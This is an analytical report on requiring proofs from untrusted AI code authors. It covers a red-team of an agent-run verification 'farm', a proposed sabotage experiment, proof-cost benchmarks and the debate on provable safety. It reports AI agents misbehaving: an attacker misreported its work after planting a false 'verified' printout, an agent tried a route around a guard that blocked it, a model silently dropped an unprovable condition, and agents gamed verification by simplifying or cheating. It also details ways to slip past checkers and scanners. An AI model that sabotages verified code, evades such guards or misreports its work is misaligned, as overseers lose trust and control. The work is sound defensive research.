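A defender can test whether the frozen specification, proof checker, list of unproved code and secured build work together by planting defects, submitting them to the real process and counting how many get through. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp did this to a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs.

### How the farm works

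Philipp calls the system a farm. Its main products are checkers, programs that decide whether a solver's written reasoning is valid. Nearly all the agents run Claude Opus 5.5. The work on a typical checker goes roughly as follows:

1. A human decides what to build.
2. Agents write a specification in Isabelle. The human reviews it for intent, and reviewing agents look for counterexamples. Each counterexample becomes a test case that the finished checker must reject.
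3. The farm freezes the specification and refuses changes from the agents that work to it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the conflict with evidence, but it can't resolve the conflict by editing.
4. Agents prove in Isabelle that whatever the checker accepts is true. Isabelle then generates a slow reference checker from the proved definitions.
5. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust and prove it correct with Verus. (One format has only the Isabelle checker.)
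6. A separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean copy and repeats every check, because the farm doesn't count evidence that an agent produces about its own work.

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and no human reads the code or the proofs. The human reviews about 5,100 lines of specification, including the copies that Verus uses. A scanning tool looks for bypasses in the code and reports a failure if they differ from those in the trust manifest.

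Another program, the *translation validator*, checks part of Verus itself. Verus turns a Rust program into an intermediate form, then turns that into queries for the solver. The validator recomputes each query from the intermediate form and compares it with the one the solver received. The earlier step, from Rust to the intermediate form, has no such check.

### Sixty-one attempts

Philipp first told AI agents to attack the farm in any way they liked, but their safety guardrails blocked or halted the attempt. The agent that coordinates the farm then wrote a fixed list of defects, and the real checks ran on each one. Other tools confirmed that the defects were real. For example, an independent solver showed that the problem in each false proof does have a solution.

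| What the defect attacked | Planted | Got through at first | Got through after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified checker, with a false proof | 5 | 0 | no fix needed |
| The translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 | no fix needed |
| The frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The scan for bypasses | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The quality of tests | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The printed verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers and the translation validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the surrounding rules and tools let through 14 of 17.

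The causes were mundane. The protection for frozen specifications covered only some ways of changing a file. The bypass scanner didn't always read a program the way the compiler does. The farm had no check for tests that can never fail, so all seven of those got through. The translation validator stopped every attack, but no rule required anyone to run it, and nobody had run it on one of the three fast checkers. The skipped proofs in libcrux were the same kind of failure.

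After the fixes, the farm stopped every defect in the catalogue. But the agents had written the fixes for exactly these defects, and Philipp acknowledges that the second run doesn't show that the fixes would stop a new variant.

### A proved program that prints the wrong answer

The most instructive of the 14 successes concerned a checker's last step, printing its verdict. The proof originally covered the decision but not the printing, so the program could correctly reject an invalid proof and then print "verified" without making any theorem false. Mutation tests had revealed this gap earlier, when all six handwritten changes to the printing code passed Verus, including one that made the checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected.

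The agents closed that gap by giving the function that prints "verified" the precondition that the claim is true. Verus then rejects any program that could call the function without first establishing the claim. After this change, all 23 changes of this kind failed verification.

The code inside the function was still unproved, and the manifest listed it as trusted. One of the autonomous attackers changed it before the guardrails halted the experiment. Under a condition that the attacker could control, the altered checker printed the accepting verdict for a proof it had rejected. It passed Verus, the bypass scanner and all the tests. The program's numeric exit status still indicated failure, so the change would have fooled a person reading the screen but not a script that checked the status. In its final report, the attacker stated that it had created nothing.

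The first repair stored a fingerprint of each trusted function's contents. An outside reviewer then found two more variants that passed, one in neighbouring code the function used and one in the function's contract. The farm now freezes the whole file and runs its checkers without outside settings that could change their behaviour. A defender can apply the same rule to every entry in a trust manifest, since listing unproved code doesn't prevent anyone from changing it.

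### Rejections that no theorem forbids

The other instructive case was one that Philipp described but didn't build. For a problem F and a submitted proof P that F has no solution, the specification of one checker comes to:

accepts(F, P) ⟹ F has no solution

*Soundness* restricts only which proofs a checker may accept, so a checker that rejects valid proofs on a hidden trigger can still be sound. Only fourteen worked examples and a set of benchmarks tested whether the checker accepted valid proofs, and a saboteur could choose a trigger that appears in none of them.

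Philipp doesn't aim to guarantee that the checker accepts all valid proofs, on the grounds that a wrong rejection reduces coverage but never compromises soundness. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a saboteur could make the checker reject the proof that comes with a particular security fix, so that the vulnerable version stays in use.

In the mutation tests, Verus caught 396 of 492 small changes to proved code that still compiled. An agent classified 32 of the 96 missed changes as ones that only made a program reject more than it should.

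As with the login routine that could reject everybody, the remedy is to specify both directions:

accepts(F, P) ⟺ P follows the rules of the proof format for F

together with a separate theorem that these rules never allow a proof of something false. The checker then has only one permitted answer for each input. Because a real checker can run out of memory, the guarantee would need a limit on the size of the proof. Running two checkers on every proof also helps, since a hidden rejection in one of them shows up as a disagreement.

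Even the stricter formula doesn't cover other outputs. A checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere would satisfy it, and Philipp's bypass scanner doesn't check for that. A sandbox can block some ways of doing this.

*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a planted defect that passed verification in IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet's code made sure that each request took effect exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the program still verified. In a payment system with this defect, a client that resent an order after losing the reply might pay twice. *DafnyCert* also mentions a tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect program to verify. The researchers in these experiments were looking for weak specifications, so their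 results show that serious verified software can have specifications that permit sabotage, but not how often an untrusted author would find such a gap.

### What the agents' own tests missed

Besides the planted defects, the farm was tested with six independent reviews of its description of what Verus's intermediate form means. The reviews took place before the description was frozen, and it failed four of them. The translation validator had reported complete success every time.

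In the fourth review, the reviewer got a false result through the entire process. The validator and a proof checker read the same text but split one specially constructed name differently, so they checked slightly different formulas, and each accepted the one it checked. The agents gave the two programs the same parsing rules, then compared them on two million altered inputs and found no disagreement.

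In another review, 18 errors were deliberately planted in the program that reads one type of solver query. The agents' original tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led to false results. It took 101 new tests to catch all 18. On another occasion, a check that was supposed to compare files had the wrong file names and compared nothing. The agent responsible for integration noticed and reported the problem.

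In each case the agent that produced the work had a passing result. Whether these were honest errors makes little difference to the defender. A reviewer with a separate task and a concrete counterexample helped. The reviewers were mostly the same model as the agents whose work they checked, so a separate context can be useful even without a different model. However, it can't remove blind spots that the whole model family shares, and Philipp recommends using a second family for one member of each pair of checkers.

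### How far the numbers can be trusted

The clean score of 44 out of 44 is less impressive than it looks, because 36 of the defects came from the translation validator's own test suite. The agents had presumably developed the validator until it passed those. That leaves eight. If these were a random sample of the attacks a saboteur might try, stopping all eight would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to

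1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

and they weren't a random sample. The theorems about the checkers are much better evidence than the eight attacks, since they cover every possible proof, within their assumptions.

The figure of 14 out of 17 isn't an estimate of real risk either, because the catalogue's author could choose hard or easy defects. It does show that the tools around the proofs had serious gaps even though every proof was valid.

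The three defects aimed at the printed verdict, which came from the autonomous attacker and the outside reviewer, all got through. The false result from the fourth review also got through when it was new, and the catalogue replayed it only after the repair. These are a handful of attacks on two weak spots, and the people and agents who found them may also have tried others that failed. Still, they are the best hint of how the farm does against attacks it hasn't yet been repaired for, and they suggest it does badly.

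*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. AI agents built a sandbox for running small coding agents, and other AI agents attacked it. Every version passed its scripted escape tests, in one case after the tests were corrected, but the first three versions had nine demonstrated high-severity weaknesses between them. The attacks went through what the container shared with the computer around it, such as files, resource limits and the model server, and none broke the container itself. As in Philipp's farm, the weaknesses were outside the core, and a fixed list of attacks had missed them. The seventh version passed 200 scripted tests, and the attackers found nothing above low severity.

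The farm has a more basic limitation as a defence against sabotage. Its guards run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed and then change the stored fingerprints to match. An incident during the tests makes this plausible. A guard blocked the coordinating agent from deleting a leftover branch of the code. The agent, which was only trying to clean up, then tried a route the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. A defender should put the guards on an account or machine that the agents can't control, which Philipp leaves to future work.

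All of this evidence comes from one author using one laptop and one family of models. Philipp writes that the episodes "show what happened, not how often it happens."

### The missing experiment

Planted defects can show where a defence fails, but they don't show how much the proof requirement adds to ordinary testing and review. To measure that, researchers would have to let a sabotaging author work with and without the proof requirement and compare the results. No such experiment seems to have been published.

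The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes adversarial evaluation of verification and enforcement systems as "systematically absent from the literature". Notes from a Toronto AI Safety Meetup (2025) describe a prototype that required proofs from a contained model. It worked poorly with the models of the time, and the notes list getting a model to write subversive code as future work. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (2026), Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler assume an adversarial code generator and argue that a proof fails silently when its assumptions break, but their position paper has no implementation or measurements. Ma and colleagues came closest to such an evaluation. Their AI attackers could write any wrong program that might still verify, but the study tested the specification and had no sabotaging author whose work somebody might accept and deploy.

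A direct experiment could have three arms, with the same tasks, the same model and the same budget of reviewing time in each:

- **Tests and review.** The author submits code, and reviewers decide whether to accept it.
- **Tests, review and a specification.** The author and reviewers also receive a frozen formal specification, but nobody has to prove anything.
- **Tests, review and a proof.** The author must also prove that the code meets the specification.

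The middle arm is needed because a specification is useful by itself. Ma and colleagues found that a correct one helped an honest model resolve more issues, so if we compared only the other two arms, we would attribute some of the specification's effect to the proof. Equal budgets also matter. Vempaty and colleagues ran the same model with and without verification, but they note that the prompts and the budgets for writing and repairing code differed, so it is hard to attribute a difference in results to the verification.

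Each arm would receive a mix of work from honest authors and from authors instructed to sabotage, and reviewers wouldn't know which is which. Most submissions should be honest, because reviewers who expect sabotage every time will check more carefully than they would in their ordinary work.

The saboteurs should be free to target the proof checker, the unproved code, the tests, the build or gaps in the specification. They should know how the defence works and be able to practise on copies of the public tools, as a real untrusted author could. Models with ordinary guardrails may refuse to plant defects, as they did in Philipp's test. The researchers would then need human attackers or a version of the model without those guardrails, which usually only its developer can provide. The sabotage can be a harmless stand-in, such as making a program in an isolated system return a marked wrong answer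 on an input the attacker picks.

The experiment needs at least the following measures.

| Measure | What to count | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Sabotaged programs that reviewers accept and that then misbehave when run | A valid proof doesn't establish that a program is harmless |
| Useful output | Tasks for which an honest author delivers accepted, working code within the budget | A defence that accepts nothing would prevent all harm |
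| False rejections | Correct honest programs that the process refuses | Proofs may be too hard to find, or specifications wrong |

To measure harm, the researchers could have each attacker reveal the trigger after the reviewers have decided, then run the accepted binary on it. They should define harm from a plain description of the task, because, as *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* warns, code can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous in a way nobody specified. The record of useful output should include cost. *please measure verification burden* proposes dividing the cost of the proof by the cost of writing the code, with the model and tools held fixed, and reporting how much the ratio varies between tasks.

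A test can detect a large difference with a manageable number of attempts. If sabotage succeeds in 30% of attempts without the proof requirement and 10% with it, the test needs about 62 independent attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Attempts on related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, so a real test would need more.

Showing that sabotage rarely succeeds takes far more attempts. Even if every attack fails, researchers need 299 independent attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out a similar limit for safety tests in general, a rate of harm below which no benchmark of feasible size gives the required evidence. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several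 orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. An average over many attempts can also mislead, because a saboteur would use its best attack, so the researchers should report each team's best attack along with the average.

They should also fix the rule for success before seeing any results, and test repairs with new attackers. In Nguyen's project, three changes to a coding agent appeared to improve it by between 1.0 and 6.2 percentage points in a first round. Nguyen then tested each change once on new tasks, under a rule fixed in advance, and none passed. Two had estimated gains slightly below zero, and the third gained 4.1 points but missed the required level of significance. Similarly, if a repaired defence has faced only the attacks it was repaired against, its apparent improvement still needs to be confirmed against new ones.

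## What the requirement costs and where it is worth imposing

The work needed to meet a proof requirement is better documented than the requirement's effect on sabotage. For decades, that work alone was usually reason enough not to require proofs, because few programs were worth years of expert effort.

### From person-years to days

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that 20 person-years of work on seL4 produced about 200,000 lines of proof, or about 10,000 lines per person-year. Three person-years of work on CompCert produced 42,000 lines.

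By 2025 models could write many short proofs. That year Bursuc and colleagues tested them on *vericoding*, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. Across more than 12,000 specifications, the models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many easy tasks inflated these rates. The tasks also differed between languages, so the rates are weak evidence of which language is easiest. *ALGOVERI* instead tests models on the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. With 15 rounds to repair its mistakes, Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

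A few months later, a coding agent wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in four days. The proof shows that one stage of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for the language of the proof assistant Rocq, preserves the meaning of every program that finishes. At seL4's pace, a proof of that length would take about nine months.

But *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) makes clear that the conditions were favourable. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, could imitate a finished proof about a closely related stage. When first asked to complete an abandoned partial proof instead, it kept repeating itself without making progress. An expert chose the order of the work and noticed that the first version of the main theorem lacked an essential part. Nobody recorded how many hours this supervision took, so the four days can't be compared directly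 with a figure in person-years. At one point the model also removed, without saying so, a condition it couldn't prove, and this was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem.

Two much larger proofs followed. In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents generated about six billion tokens of output. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. People had taken six years to formalise one early part of that classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, which they finished in 2012. Line counts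 exaggerate the progress because machine-written proofs tend to be wordy, but the agents did save a lot of time.

### VeriContest in May and October

For programs, the clearest sign of the change is a pair of results on one benchmark. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 problems from programming contests, each with a specification, a Rust program and a Verus proof. GPT-5.5 had the best end-to-end score of the ten models they tested. On its first attempt it produced:

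- a working program from a prose description for 97.51% of problems
- a correct specification from the description for 57.16%
- a valid proof, given the specification and the program, for 13.82%
- all three from the description alone for 6.76%

On a sample of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair with the verifier's error messages raised the proof rate to 48.5%.

The paper appeared in May. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that they had translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved them all in about 35 hours. The median proof cost $1.20, the most expensive $5.67 and the whole run $1,792.

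Serbanuta and colleagues sell the verifier they used, and their agents could revise each proof up to 40 times, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. They also ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and Opus 5.5 solved 49 of them in up to ten rounds. It may have seen some of those proofs, which were public, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy.

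In both October runs the model received a correct specification, and no newer end-to-end score seems to be public. A rough calculation shows what would limit one. If every proof succeeded, and GPT-5.5's other two rates were independent, it would solve

0.5716 × 0.9751 ≈ 56%

of the problems from the description alone. Newer models presumably write better specifications, but on these problems the specification is now a bigger obstacle than the proof.

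### From theorems to large systems

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, that one-line statement was the only Lean that humans wrote during the run. A reader can check it in a minute, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. Software specifications are rarely that short. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines and the median specification has 26, even though the tasks are small, self-contained puzzles that somebody had already described exactly.

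Unlike a mathematical theorem, software also affects things outside itself. A payment system writes to disks and exchanges messages with other machines, so a proof about it has to make assumptions about what a disk contains after a power cut and what happens if a message arrives twice. Any of these assumptions could be wrong about the real system. The requirements can change too. Fermat's theorem has stayed the same since 1637, but the owners of a payment system may change what they need from it every month.

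Size alone also makes proof harder. In *Vero*, agents write and prove whole Lean projects, based on real repositories, from specifications that people have reviewed. With 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The missing proofs tended to depend on facts about many functions at once. In the other agents' runs, specifications that needed no supporting lemmas passed 83.9% of the time, while those at the end of a chain of four or more passed 50.6% of the time. Successful agents built shared libraries of lemmas.

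The Fermat project suggests that this difficulty is temporary. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorems and their dependencies. With similar tools and more time, current models may well finish most of *Vero*'s projects. But more proof work would not fix a vague requirement or a wrong assumption about a disk.

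The benchmarks also leave out much of what a defender needs to know. *Vero* contains no programs whose correctness depends on several processes running at once. *AutoSpec* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks don't systematically test agents on real programs translated mechanically for proof. Public answers can also distort results on real code. *SeVerus* (2026), which tests agents on six Rust repositories, discarded a first set of runs over access to the original proofs and repeated them without the internet. Serbanuta and colleagues write that they don't yet know how much of their success carries over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

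### What else it costs

Proofs cost a dollar or two each, so the main expense is people's time. If a reviewer charges $100 an hour and spends one minute on each line of a 26-line specification, the review costs about $43, or 24 times what Serbanuta and colleagues paid for the proofs of an average problem. One minute is also very little time to check a line that an adversary may have tampered with.

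The requirement also makes defenders reject correct code. All of the VeriContest programs were correct, so a defender relying on GPT-5.5 with ten rounds of repair would have rejected about half of them. A defender relying on Opus 5.5 would have rejected one in 50 on the longest proofs. But Xie and colleagues had already left out tasks that need floating-point numbers, the usual way computers represent fractions, or certain complex data structures, because Verus doesn't support them. Serbanuta and colleagues had to re-encode the program or specification for 27 problems, for instance by replacing hash tables with plain lists. An honest author may have to give up a sensible design because the verifier can't handle it.

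The accepted programs may also be slower. In five *Vero* runs, the agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original code. Zhao and colleagues also found such simplification, along with outright cheating, and excluding both lowered Gemini-3 Flash's score in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. Simplification is a natural response to a rule that rewards provability, but it gives a saboteur an innocent explanation for slow code. The defender therefore needs to require speed as well as a proof.

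The delay is usually modest. The median VeriContest proof took 3.4 minutes and the slowest just over an hour, though proving a large system could take days. Delay matters most when an urgent security fix has to wait for its proof. If the defender accepts urgent fixes without proofs, the untrusted author has a reason to make its changes look urgent. It is safer to switch off the affected feature or have a trusted author write a temporary fix.

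The harm from false confidence is harder to estimate. Tests showed that 60 of the 1,006 VeriContest specifications still allowed wrong answers after experts had reviewed them. One of these specifications was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 twice if the number is absent, but it also accepted results such as −9 and −8. A team that sees "verified" next to such a function may stop testing it, and is then worse off than if it had never asked for a proof.

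### Choosing targets

The costs and benefits can go into one formula. Let C be the extra cost of the requirement for a component, H the harm from successful sabotage, and q₀ and q₁ the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the requirement. The requirement is worth its cost if the chance that the author attempts sabotage is greater than

C / (H × (q₀ − q₁))

Suppose that proofs for an access-control engine cost $50,000, that sabotage would cost $100 million, and that the requirement cuts an attempt's chance of success from 30% to 10%. The threshold is then

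50,000 / (100,000,000 × 0.2) = 0.25%

For a web page, suppose the cost is the same, the harm is $1 million, and the chance falls only from 30% to 27%, because most of the page has no useful specification. The threshold is 167%, so the requirement isn't worth its cost even if sabotage is certain.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The formula is more useful for comparing components than for deciding about a single one, and rough answers to five questions are enough to compare them.

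1. **How much harm could the component do?** This depends on what the component can reach, whatever its purpose. A logging library that runs inside the payment program can read the same data as the payment code.
2. **How long is the specification compared with the code?** If it is nearly as long, reviewers might as well read the code.
3. **How much specification freedom is left?** A saboteur can use whatever the specification leaves open.
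4. **How much of the component will stay unproved?** The saboteur can also go there.
5. **How often do the requirements change?** Every change to the specification needs a new review. A change to the code under the same specification needs only a new proof, which is now cheap.

A saboteur also reacts to the defender's choices. If one component has a proof and an unproven neighbour can reach the same data, the saboteur will target the neighbour. It makes more sense to require proofs for every component through which an attacker could reach one valuable asset than to scatter proofs across a system.

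| | Decompression library | Access-control engine | Web interface | Machine-learning research code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | High, since many programs include it | Very high | Medium to high | Usually low, very high for safety tests |
| Specification relative to code | Short | Short | About as long | Often impossible to write |
| Specification freedom | None, if complete | None, if complete | Large | Large |
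| Unproved part | Small | Small | Most of it | Most of it |
| Changes to requirements | Rare | Rare for the engine, frequent for its policies | Weekly | Daily |
| Sensible rule | Full proof | Full proof | Containment | Proofs for selected parts |

**The decompression library** is close to ideal for requiring proofs. A valid compressed file has exactly one correct decompressed form, and the specification can follow the published format in the simplest way, without the optimizations that make a real program fast. The specification must also state which files to reject and how much memory the program may use. Otherwise, the author can make the program crash on a chosen file. The format may stay the same for decades, so an untrusted author can keep submitting faster versions to be checked against the same specification.

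Many organisations should start with the access-control engine. Its specification can be a slow, simple program that evaluates a policy and returns "grant" or "refuse", and the engine must always return the same answer. The remaining weaknesses are outside the engine, since somebody who can rewrite the policies or feed it false information about who is asking doesn't need to tamper with it. If the untrusted model also writes the policies, they need their own proofs, for example that no policy lets outsiders read the payroll.

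**The web interface** would need a specification of every page and button, and the design would have changed before anyone finished reviewing that specification. The interface can still do damage because it handles the passwords people type, so it is better to treat it as hostile. Proved code on the server makes the decisions, and a verified layer limits what the page can request. That layer is much easier to prove correct than the page itself. A malicious page could still display one account number and submit another, so for large payments a bank can show the details again on a second device whose software has a different author.

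**Machine-learning research code** is the hardest of the four. A training script should produce a good model, but no formula defines one. Researchers also don't know in advance what an experiment will show, so a saboteur could make a safety method look better than it is without anybody recognising the result as wrong. The calculations mostly use floating-point numbers, which many verification tools handle badly. Some parts still have exact specifications. A proof can show that no test example appears in the training data, that the scoring function computes the published formula, and that loading a data file can't run a program hidden in it. For the rest, a second team using a different model can rewrite the experiment and compare the results.

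### The wider dispute over provable safety

Some researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, see proof as the route to safe AI in general, not only safe code. The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds tools for a related approach, in which people model the relevant part of the world mathematically and specify which outcomes are acceptable. An AI's plan goes ahead only if there is a proof that, in the model, it is certain or very likely to lead to an acceptable outcome.

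Sceptics answer that people can't write most harms down as formulas. Von Hippel gives the example of a model that teaches someone to make a chemical weapon. The harm depends on what the reader already knows and intends to do, which the text alone doesn't show.

An insulin pump shows where the two sides disagree. Engineers can use existing methods to prove that the pump's software never orders more than two units of insulin in an hour. To prove that the patient's blood sugar stays at a safe level, they would need a model of how the patient's body absorbs insulin, and the theorem would be about that model, not the body itself.

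Supporters of proof can use a conservative model and prove that the dose is safe for every absorption rate between two limits. But only measurement can show that a patient stays within those limits. Engineers already accept such gaps in medical devices and cover them with safety margins and trials, because an ordinary pump meets the cases its designers overlooked only by chance. An AI that plans actions in the physical world and is trying to cause harm might search for those cases. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for the very capable AI that Tegmark and Omohundro worry about most, because it would be good at finding where the model is wrong.

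The disputes about software are easier to settle by experiment. They concern whether models can produce the proofs, whether checkers can withstand malicious proofs, and whether specifications cover what matters. The sceptics' argument about cost has lost most of its force for small programs with good specifications. Their argument about specifications still holds for much ordinary software, including web pages and research code, even though neither involves the physical world.
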